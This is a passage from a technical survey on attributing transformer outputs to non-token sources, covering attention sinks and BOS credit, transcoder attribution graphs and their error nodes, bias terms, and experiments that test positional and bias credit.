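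To see how constant the outputs are in practice, Ruscio and colleagues compared each head's output at position 64 across texts. A cosine similarity of 1 means the output always points in the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average was 0.66 for the tenth of heads that attended most to position 0 and 0.14 for the tenth that attended least. In Mistral, the averages were 0.49 and 0.06. The heads that attended most to the fixed BOS token therefore produced outputs closer to a fixed vector.

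In Qwen-2.5-3B, which adds no BOS token, the corresponding averages were 0.40 and 0.49, so attending to the first token did not make outputs more alike. In this model, the value vector at position 0 depends on the text's first token. In the experiment with 300 prompts, the two heads from whose output that token could be identified gave it more than 99% of their attention. These heads pass on the token's identity, but the experiment doesn't show how much this matters to Qwen's predictions.

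The sink is therefore constant apart from its weight in Llama and Mistral with BOS, but it is an input in Qwen. Even in Qwen, part of the sink's value vector may be the same for all first tokens. One could estimate that part by averaging the vector over many different first tokens.

A sink at position 0 can't store information about the tokens after it, because the causal mask stops that information from reaching it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a dispute between researchers who see a sink as a null position and others who see it as a staging area for information that the model collects later. The mask rules out the second view for position 0.

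Ruscio and colleagues tested for stored information by training a classifier to guess which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about, using the vector at one position. At the most attended positions, all in Qwen, accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached 41.5% at a position in Mistral that received less than 0.4% of the attention. The low figure was predictable, since the first token can carry only what a single word suggests about the topic. The high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same test gave 31% and 34% at the BOS position in Llama and Mistral, where the vector never changes and so has no information about the topic.

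Experiments by Yoo and colleagues suggest that the sink stays nearly constant even when it can collect information. They changed the mask in their video models so that the sink could attend to later tokens. Its outputs barely changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points.

They also removed attention heads one at a time and found that attention to the sink did not predict a head's importance. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised overall performance by 1.36%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91%. Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value vectors are useful. But an average sink score can hide positions like C, where a usually idle head supplies a lot of content. Such a head would be important even if its sink term were always zero.

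### The BOS share of credit in ADAG

Sinks can dominate an attribution even when their value vectors are small. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups a language model's neurons by what they do and describes each group in words. For each neuron, it computes how much of the activation comes from each token, using gradient times input with the relevance rules of RelP. These rules freeze the attention weights, so no credit passes through queries and keys. BOS can therefore receive credit only through its value vectors, not for drawing attention away from other tokens.

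Arora and colleagues measured how far back in a text neurons depend on earlier tokens. They chose 128 feed-forward neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the model on 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. For each neuron, they selected the 20 texts in which it fired most strongly and computed the credit of every token in them.

In later layers, most of the credit went to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Arora and colleagues suspect attention sinks are the reason, since neurons in these layers depend on attention for information from other positions. They then excluded BOS from the input credits in all their experiments.

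The BOS token may receive most of the credit, despite its small value vectors, because it stands in for missing biases. Llama has no bias parameters, so a neuron that needs a constant offset could get it from a token that is present in every text. Many heads across many layers can each add a small amount in the same direction, while contributions from words partly cancel. If this explanation is correct, a neuron's BOS credit should be similar across texts, and BOS should receive a smaller share in models with biases. Arora and colleagues did not test either prediction. They also used the texts that activated each neuron most, so the BOS share could be different on ordinary text.

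### Renormalization

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 and its credits are 0.70 for BOS, 0.20 for one word and 0.10 for another. If we drop BOS and rescale the other two credits to sum to one, the words get 0.67 and 0.33. A reader would conclude that the word with the larger credit accounted for two thirds of the activation, when it accounted for a fifth.

A second neuron with credits of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 gives the same result after rescaling. The two words together supply 90% of the second neuron's activation, compared with 30% for the first neuron. The rescaled credits correctly show that the first word contributes twice as much as the second, but no longer show how much either word contributes.

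In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues exclude BOS and report that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Their percentages appear to be shares of the credit left after BOS is removed. If they were shares of all the credit, the percentages would change, but the conclusion would hold because nearby tokens would explain even less of the later layers.

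Excluding BOS makes sense for grouping neurons, however. *ADAG* compares neurons by the cosine similarity of their credits. If one neuron has credits of 0.70 for BOS, 0.30 for "Dallas" and 0 for "capital", and another has 0.70, 0 and 0.30, their similarity is 0.84 with BOS and 0 without it. If BOS were included, most late neurons would look alike because they all share that entry.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) excludes it for a similar reason. The paper compares the credits for a Llama model's answer with those for its explanation of that answer, to check whether both depended on the same parts of the prompt. BOS and the chat template's markers would have made the two lists look more similar than they were. One of the paper's two attribution methods, which replaces random sets of tokens with padding, also keeps BOS and the markers in place in every altered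 prompt. This goes further than deleting their credits from a finished list, because the method never measures their effect.

### Excluding, separating or subtracting

The next table shows four ways to report the neuron with credits of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, assuming that BOS receives an average credit of 0.65 over many texts.

| Treatment | Constant | BOS | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
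| Exclude and rescale | | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Exclude only | | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Separate entry | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Subtract the average | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Giving BOS a separate entry is the best default. It takes no extra work, preserves completeness, and lets a reader hide the BOS credit later. Software that colors tokens by their credit should print the BOS share next to the text and leave it out of the color scale, since one very large value makes all the others look pale.

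Subtracting the average is more useful for finding what is specific to this text. In the example, 0.65 of the activation would be there in a typical text, and only 0.05 of the BOS credit is specific to this one. The average depends on which texts are chosen. It should come from similar positions, because early positions have few tokens to attend to and so give BOS more weight.

If BOS is the same in every text, even the remaining 0.05 comes from the other tokens, which changed the attention weights and the neuron's response. At position C in the first example, BOS contributed 0.12 less than average because a word drew attention away from it. A method with frozen attention attributes that −0.12 to BOS, although the word caused it.

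Excluding sinks other than BOS requires a rule for finding them, and existing rules can fail. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. The attention weights from each position sum to one, so tokens receive a total of one on average, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, the rule could never identify a sink in a text of 256 tokens.

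Yoo and colleagues found the opposite problem with a rule designed for models that read images. In the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the rule classified most tokens as sinks. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, these included tokens for the parts of the picture that showed one. Excluding those tokens would remove the evidence for the answer. A rule based on extremely large activations typically found one sink per layer.

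### Models built to avoid sinks

Some newer models have a built-in way for a head to do nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The weights on the tokens can now sum to less than one, and the missing weight has no value vector. If $b$ took over the 0.90 that BOS has at position A, the output would be 0.42, with 0.30 from the first word and 0.12 from the second. With frozen attention, these credits are complete.

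The constant remains, however. Without $b$ the output would be 4.2, so $b$ reduces the words' contribution just as BOS did. But $b$ is a parameter, so it never appears in a list of tokens, whereas a BOS sink does, even if its credit is misleading.

A learned sink also doesn't always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the gpt-oss design. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final model, partly for this reason. Attributions for a model with learned sinks may therefore still need an entry for the first token.

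Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number that the model computes from the text. At position A, a gate of 0.1 would reduce the words' 4.2 to the same 0.42. If the gate is frozen, the words receive all of this credit. Under AttnLRP's equal-split rule, the gate receives 0.21 and passes it back to the tokens that determined its value, probably including the current one. With gating, the head no longer needs a fixed token to absorb its attention. A reader can trace the reduction in the head's output back to the text, though the amount of credit traced this way still depends on the rule for products.

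Li and colleagues suppressed sinks during training in two other ways. One replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the weights need not sum to one. The other keeps the softmax and normalizes each head's output. They present both results as support for their averaging account. The normalized version also learned faster.

Both results fit equally well with the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. A sigmoid head doesn't need a sink because it can give every token a weight near zero, and a sink wouldn't help a head with a normalized output because normalization would scale a small output back up to the usual length. The experiments show that sinks are avoidable, but not why ordinary models develop them.

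Vision transformers have a related problem, in which a few background patches develop very long vectors and attract attention. As *BOS Summary* (2026) notes, this led researchers to add register tokens, which are learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. A heatmap can omit the registers and still cover the whole image.

A register starts out as a constant, like BOS, but most vision transformers have no causal mask, so it can collect information from every patch. How to treat its credit therefore depends on where the backward pass stops. If the pass runs back to the input, the register's own credit belongs to a learned constant, and credit for anything it collected from the patches returns to those patches. In a middle layer, the register's credit reflects both the constant and information from the whole image, so omitting it would discard part of the image's contribution.

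## Attribution graphs and their non-token nodes

An attribution graph traces an output back through the model's intermediate steps instead of going straight to the tokens. Its nodes include internal features and reconstruction errors as well as tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt runs from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG".

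### Building the graph for one prompt

The first step is to replace the feed-forward blocks. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates these blocks with millions of features, only a few of which are active on any token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(x^{\ell}W_{enc}^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}a^{\ell'}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}.$$

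Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the block's true output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

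These errors compound from layer to layer. When the largest transcoder replaced the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the error, $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$, back at every layer and position and freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's.

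Between one feature and the next, everything is now linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}d_s^{\,\ell}\,J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,u_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the vector with which the target reads the stream. The matrix $J$ adds up every route between the two positions through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, the vector it writes matches the target's reading vector with a strength of 1.5, and the only route is a head with an attention weight of 0.4. The edge is then $2\cdot1.5\cdot0.4=1.2$. The attention weight scales the edge but has no node of its own.

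The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, the value before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. With their default settings, the pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behavior.

### What gets a node

| Source | Treatment in the graph |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Nodes without incoming edges |
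| Active features | Nodes with incoming edges |
| Reconstruction errors | Nodes without incoming edges, one per layer and position |
| Logits | Nodes without outgoing edges |
| Attention weights | Frozen |
| Rotations, distance penalties and the causal mask | Frozen as part of the attention weights |
| Normalization divisors | Frozen |
| Feed-forward biases | No node; features reproduce their effect or error nodes contain it |
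| Biases in attention and layer normalization | Constant term, in models that have them |

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Cross-Layer TopK* that the transcoder has no biases. If a feed-forward block adds the same offset to every text, either some features supply that offset or it ends up in the error nodes.

Biases elsewhere in the model are not accounted for in this way. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), whose method Ameisen and colleagues extended, a node's incoming edges add up to its attribution if there is no transcoder error and the graph includes the bias terms. Llama 3 and Qwen3 have no biases in attention or normalization, so the sum is not missing any terms from those components. In GPT-2, the edges among the four kinds of node fall short of the total by a constant, so an exact sum needs a separate entry for it.

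### The share of influence that starts at error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much consists of errors. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to one. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence on the logit is the total strength of all paths from it to the logit.

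The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that comes from the token embeddings along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. In the following small graph, feature A feeds feature B, and B feeds the logit.

| Node | Input from tokens | Input from features | Input from errors | Weight in the average |
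|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 90% | | 10% | 0.45 |
| Feature B | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Logit | | 75% | 25% | 1 |

The replacement score is $0.75\cdot(0.60\cdot0.90+0.25)=0.59$. The remaining 41% of the influence starts at error nodes. The completeness score is higher, at 0.81, because it counts the error at each step separately instead of multiplying the losses along a path.

Published graphs show the same gap. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was almost the same, 0.78, but the share from error nodes rose to 63%. Zhuo and colleagues chose the active features jointly across layers and reached average scores of 0.902 and 0.617 on 100 prompts in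 Qwen3-8B-Base, so 38% of the influence still started at error nodes even though about 90% of each node's input was accounted for.

A graph can be complete in the sense that its credits add up and still have a low completeness score. For a model without biases, a graph that includes its error nodes accounts for every preactivation exactly. The scores also use absolute values, so two error nodes that contribute +2 and −2 to a logit lower both scores even though their effects on the logit cancel.

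Neither score counts the frozen attention patterns as unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues also left out prompts in which the predicted token had already appeared, which removes simple copying from the test. Copying depends heavily on where the model attends, so the scores provide little information about the cases in which freezing attention leaves the most unexplained.

### A source without an explanation

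An error node has no incoming edges, so in the graph it looks like a token embedding or a bias. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". But in the model, the error is the difference between two functions of the residual stream, $y^\ell(x^\ell)-\hat y^\ell(x^\ell)$, and the residual stream depends on the tokens. Changing a word earlier in the prompt changes the error, though the graph has no edge from that word to the error node.

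An error node is therefore a mediator whose causes the graph doesn't trace. Part of a token's influence passes through it, and the graph attributes that part to the error instead of the token. The trace stops there, so no influence is counted twice. But adding up the paths from a token gives only the influence that runs through features and direct connections.

*Circuit Tracing* includes a graph of Haiku refusing a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder failed because the prompt was unlike typical text. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by several laboratories that reproduced the method, also found that errors often prevent researchers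 from tracing the important circuits.

Attention sinks may cause a similar problem. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely long vectors while training their transcoder, and almost all of these were first tokens. A transcoder not trained on such vectors will probably reconstruct them badly, so the part of a sink's contribution that comes from feed-forward blocks would appear as errors at the first position. For GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and excluded it from attribution.

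### Expanding the attention scores

A graph built with frozen attention also leaves out a different kind of cause, namely why the model attended to one word rather than another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

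Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention scores. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream at every layer. At the position that attends, the query position $q$, the stream becomes

$$x_q=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b+e_q ,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its vector, $b$ is the autoencoder's bias and $e_q$ is what the reconstruction misses. The attended position $k$, which supplies the key, has the same form with activations $g_j$ and error $e_k$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

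$$s_{qk}=\Big(\sum_i f_iv_i+b+e_q\Big)\,W_{QK}\,\Big(\sum_j g_jv_j+b+e_k\Big)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of parts, and these terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalizes the stream before attention, each part must first go through that normalization with the divisor frozen.

In a simple case, every part is a single number and $W_{QK}$ is 1. The query is $2+1+0.5=3.5$ and the key is $1.5+0.4+0.1=2$, where the terms in each sum are a feature, the bias and the error, in that order. The score is $3.5\cdot2=7$.

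| | Key feature (1.5) | Key bias (0.4) | Key error (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature (2) | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Query bias (1) | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Query error (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The five terms that involve an error add up to 1.3, or 19% of the score. This share is larger than the error's share of the query (14%) or the key (5%) because a term involves an error if either its query part or its key part is an error.

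The two biases have different effects, as do the query and key biases in Qwen2.5. The middle column adds 1.4 to the score of every token, so the softmax cancels it, provided all positions have the same normalization scale. The query bias still affects attention because it adds 1.5 to the score of the token with the feature, whatever the text at the query position is about.

Kamath and colleagues found terms of this kind in Haiku. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model answers "B", the option with 1945. In the heads responsible, the query bias interacts with features that mark a correct answer. They infer that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. In a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the query bias interacts with features for names. An expansion restricted to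 pairs of features would miss both interactions, which is another reason to be careful about dropping biases.

To connect the scores to the rest of the graph, Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge. This requires edges that span only one layer, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore build the graph from the autoencoders' features instead of transcoder features. This makes influence through the feed-forward blocks nonlinear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also tried two alternatives that kept the transcoders, but these accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the attributions.

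The expansion explains attention scores, not attention weights. A token's weight can rise because another token's score fell, and the terms for the first token's score don't show this. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms at every position, but finding the important competing tokens still takes manual inspection.

### Position in the expanded scores

In a model with rotary encoding, part of the score has no source in the residual stream. The rotation acts on queries and keys after the model has computed them from the stream, so the score becomes

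$$s_{qk}=x_q\,W_Q\,R_{q-k}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_k^{\top},$$

where $R_{q-k}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. As Kamath and colleagues note, such scores reflect positional information that the stream does not contain. They expect the method to extend to these models, since one can multiply out the brackets as before with a different matrix for each distance.

Position then affects every term but has no term of its own. If the query and key each have two entries and point in the same direction, rotating one by 60 degrees relative to the other multiplies their score by 0.5. The 3.00 for the two features becomes 1.50, and the list doesn't show that distance halved it. One could instead report 3.00 for the features and −1.50 for the distance, relative to a distance of zero.

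The middle column no longer cancels either. It adds 1.4 to a token at distance zero but only 0.7 to a token at 60 degrees, so it now adds more at some distances than at others, like the key biases in Qwen2.5.

Some positional information enters the residual stream through the causal mask and the first token, and autoencoder features could represent it. Kamath and colleagues left positional effects aside in the "Aunt Sally" example. They expect these effects to matter when a text contains several names with titles, because the model should then attend to the most recent one.

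### RelP and graphs without error nodes

Error nodes exist because a transcoder is an approximation. A graph built from the model's own neurons doesn't need them, but it needs a way to pass credit through the neurons' activation functions. RelP, a method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, provides one. It makes the same four changes as LibraGrad: it treats attention weights, normalization divisors and the gates of activation functions as constants, and it splits credit equally between two branches that are multiplied together. For linear layers, RelP allows several relevance rules, including the epsilon rule.

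RelP scores a component $n$ as attribution patching does, except that a coefficient $\rho_n$ replaces the gradient:

$$c(n)=\big(n(x_{\text{patch}})-n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^{\top}\rho_n .$$

RelP computes the coefficient by passing the output back through the original run with the relevance rules. Deriving these rules leaves a remainder of constants and approximation errors at each layer, and RelP gives it no node. Omitting the biases does no harm because they cancel between the two prompts.

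Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside a chosen set with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. They also tested a version with a baseline of zero instead of a second prompt. Bias terms no longer cancel in that version, but this doesn't affect Llama because it has no bias terms.

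The graphs in *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, have only tokens, neurons and logits as nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives such graphs a replacement score of 1.0 if they include every neuron. When only 10 to 100 units per token were active, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

A score of 1.0 means that no influence starts at an error node. But a neuron graph freezes more of the computation than a transcoder graph does, including activation gates that depend on the input. Transcoder graphs have low scores partly because they represent unexplained computation as error nodes, while neuron graphs leave some of it in the frozen gates, which have no node.

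### The effective bias in DifFRACT

Constants become harder to ignore when the model has many of them. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in steps. The blocks they study process text and image tokens with separate weights and connect the two through attention. Each graph explains the preactivation $h^*$ of one feature at one position and one step. The sources are earlier features, reconstruction errors and input embeddings, and everything else goes into a single number, the effective bias:

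$$b^*_{\text{eff}}=b_{enc}+u\cdot s_{tc}+u\cdot\big(s_{mlp}\odot(1+c_{tc})\big)+\beta_{ov}+\beta_{dec}+\beta_{attn}.$$

Here $u$ is the vector with which the feature reads its input, and $c_{tc}$ is a scaling factor that depends on the denoising step.

| Term | What it contains |
|---|---|
| $b_{enc}$ | The feature's own encoder bias |
| $u\cdot s_{tc}$ | A shift that adapts the transcoder to the denoising step |
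| $u\cdot(s_{mlp}\odot(1+c_{tc}))$ | A shift that the image model adds after normalization, before the feed-forward block |
| $\beta_{ov}$ | What the frozen attention layers would output if the residual streams were zero, from their biases and input shifts |
| $\beta_{dec}$ | The decoder biases of earlier transcoders |
| $\beta_{attn}$ | Rounding differences between the original and the recomputed attention outputs |

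The three $\beta$ terms add up contributions from many layers and positions, each multiplied by its linear effect on the feature. The sources' credits sum to $h^*-b^*_{\text{eff}}$. If a feature has a preactivation of 5 and an effective bias of 2, the graph divides only the remaining 3 among the sources.

Counting the decoder biases as part of the reconstruction errors would give the same total, but Mazur and colleagues keep the two separate so that an error node contains only what the transcoder failed to capture. This makes their error nodes easier to interpret than those of a transcoder without biases, where the error may also include a constant offset.

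Across 86 graphs, error nodes supplied an average of 19.3% of $h^*-b^*_{\text{eff}}$. The share was 3.5% for features on text tokens and 30.1% for features on image tokens. These are signed shares of the edges that enter the explained feature directly, so they are not comparable with replacement scores, which use absolute values and follow whole paths. They also don't measure the size of the effective bias, which Mazur and colleagues subtract before calculating the shares.

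They call the terms in the effective bias input-independent, which is true only within one graph. The image model computes its shifts from the denoising step and a summary vector of the prompt, so a different prompt changes the third term. $\beta_{ov}$ depends on how attention divides its weight between text and image, and the multipliers in all three $\beta$ terms depend on frozen attention weights and divisors. Part of the prompt's influence on a feature can therefore pass through a number that the graph leaves out. The formula already computes each of the six terms, so reporting them separately would take little extra work. Comparing them across prompts would show which are constant.

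## How to test credit given to something other than a token

Most tests of attribution methods mask tokens, which leaves position, biases and the rest of the computation in place. To test the credit given to one of these other sources, a researcher has to change that source, keep as much else as possible the same, and compare the change in the output with the credit.

| Source | Change | What the result shows | How it can leave the model's normal range |
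|---|---|---|---|
| Position | New position indices for the same tokens | Whether the output depends on the positional encoding | Training may rarely have used those indices or distances |
| Bias | Zero, or the bias's average contribution | What the bias supplies, or what this text does to it | Later layers expect the usual offset |
| Normalization scale | Old scale kept while a component is removed | The part of the effect that bypasses the scale | Normalized vectors have an unusual length |
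| Attention sink | Sink moved, replaced or hidden | Whether attention follows the token or the place | Freed attention brings in content that the model normally keeps out |

### Changing position indices

The simplest position test adds the same number to every token's position index, which keeps the distances between tokens the same. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) reports that models with absolute position vectors performed poorly after such shifts. Models that fill in blanks did much better when their opening marker kept its usual position, so part of the loss came from moving the marker rather than the words.

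Ordinary software can change a text's position indices by accident. Some programs add padding to the left of a text, then count positions from the start of the padding. A text of $L$ tokens padded to width $T$ then gets the positions $T-L$ to $T-1$ instead of 0 to $L-1$. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found that changing the width changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons for GPT-2 classifiers, even though the text, the weights and the tokens visible to attention stayed the same. Counting from the first real token removed the effect, so the position indices were the cause.

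The original GPT-2 seems less sensitive, since its most likely next token stayed the same under moderate shifts, according to *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025). Kasa and colleagues trained their classifiers from random weights on five small tasks, so some position vectors may have had little training. If so, a changed label shows that the model depends on the index, but not that it learned anything useful from it.

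Models with relative encodings should give the same answers when position indices are shifted, however much they use order. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shifted indices by 16 to 1,024 places. Models with absolute positions changed their answers, while rotary and ALiBi models kept theirs at full numerical precision as long as the distances between tokens stayed the same. Testing credit for order in a rotary model therefore requires changing the distances between tokens.

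In *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives*, Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) rotated keys in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as if their tokens stood 16 or 128 places further along, and left the query, values and mask unchanged. They did this 92,160 times and compared the change in the model's preference for an answer with two estimates. The first multiplied the gradient with respect to position by the size of the shift. On one task its average error was 0.160, compared with 0.057 for predicting no effect. It was also worse than predicting no effect on the other two tasks.

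The gradient fails because rotations are periodic. A shift of 16 places turns the fastest pair of numbers in a key by 16 radians, more than two and a half full circles, but the pairs in the slowest group by at most about 0.0015 radians, so a straight-line estimate works for the slow pairs but not for the fast ones. The other estimate computed the rotation and the softmax exactly and used a gradient only for the rest of the network. Its error was about half that of predicting no effect. PA-LRP, the relevance method with positional entries, does not use a gradient with respect to position, so these results don't test it directly, but one could compare its credits with the same measured effects.

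Rotating keys in one layer measures the direct effect of distance in that layer, while reordering the prompt measures the total effect of order. Huang and colleagues found that in the first layer, the rotation explained nearly all of the head's response to a real reordering. In layers 14 and 21, about 94% to 98% of the response came from changes in the token vectors, because earlier layers had already processed the new order.

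In a related experiment, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) swaps the whole keys of two positions in a number sequence from a chosen layer onward, but leaves each position's values in place. If the model finds the relevant number through its key, the swap should shift probability toward the answer that follows from the other position. This tests credit for the query-key path as a whole, but it can't isolate position because a key also contains information about the token.

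### Changing biases, scales and sinks

Setting a bias to zero can change the output by a different amount than the bias's entry in an attribution. In the earlier ReLU example, the bias of 0.4 has an entry of 0.4 in text B, where the tokens contribute −0.2 and −0.1 and the output is 0.1. Without the bias, the input to the ReLU is −0.3, so the output falls by only 0.1, to zero. Both numbers are correct, because the entry is the amount the bias adds to the sum, while the experiment measures how much the output falls when the bias is removed.

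Replacing the bias's contribution with its average instead measures how much that contribution varies with the text. The contributions in texts A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.27. The replacement therefore lowers the output by 0.13 in A and B and raises it by 0.27 in C. It also keeps the average output the same, which reduces the kind of damage that removing the bias part of the input did to BERT's output layer.

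Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the software. The token credits from LRP with frozen attention should then sum to the logit, apart from rounding and the effect of the small stabilizer, so any larger gap points to a programming error. AttnLRP would have a gap even in correct code because of its softmax rule. The check tests only whether the credits add up correctly, not whether they describe the model well.

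For normalization, the experiment removes a component twice, once with the old scale and once with a new one. In the example with components $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, removing the first at the old scale of 3.54 leaves $(0,1.13)$. This vector is unusual because its root mean square is 0.8, while RMSNorm without a gain always produces a root mean square of 1. At the last layer this does no harm, because only a linear step follows. In earlier layers, attention and feed-forward blocks would receive vectors shorter than any they received in training, so an effect measured there partly reflects their response to unfamiliar input.

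Moving a sink token changes its position, its neighbors and what it can attend to. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) describes a more selective test for a robot-control model whose attention concentrates on the two ends of a row of 50 action tokens. The test keeps the unrotated queries and keys and shifts only the rotary positions by 25 places, so the two extreme positions fall on tokens in the middle. The attention follows the positions if it moves to the middle, and the tokens if it stays on the original end tokens. A second version also removes the rotation from earlier layers, because they may already have written position information into the vectors.

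In a language model, this edit would leave the causal mask in place, so the first token would still attend only to itself. If the attention sink stayed at the first position, it could depend on either the token or the mask. Researchers would also have to put a different token first to find out which.

### Leave-one-out and the value path

Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses it to test AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits credit equally between the factors at each multiplication. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4 has output 24. The rule gives the three factors credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output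 by 24.

The paper then compared two attention networks without a softmax, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They had the same weights and computed the same function, but grouped their multiplications differently. AttnLRP's credits for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients' credits matched perfectly. Agreement between equivalent networks does not make a method accurate, though. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP's correlation with it was close to zero.

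The paper compared AttnLRP on BERT with CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights and sends all credit through the values. The inputs were sentences from film reviews in the SST dataset and whole reviews from IMDB. The deletion score compares the effect of masking the least credited tokens first with the effect of masking the most credited tokens first.

| Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
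| Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Deletion score, SST | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Deletion score, IMDB | 6.36 | 6.75 |

The value path agrees much better with leave-one-out on single sentences, mostly because of the middle and later layers. This advantage nearly disappears on whole reviews. Long reviews often repeat an opinion, so removing one word may change little even if the model uses it. AttnLRP does slightly better on the deletion score on SST, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

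The SST result is surprising because masking a token also frees the attention it received for other tokens, and CP-LRP can't represent that. One explanation is that the freed attention matters, but AttnLRP's softmax rule estimates its effect so badly that ignoring it works better.

This is a problem for rotary positional credit, which travels through the queries and keys. CP-LRP blocks that path, so it gives every rotation zero credit, even in a model that gets the answer wrong when distances change. PA-LRP's positional entries come from the steps the paper criticizes, namely the softmax rule and the equal split of credit in products.

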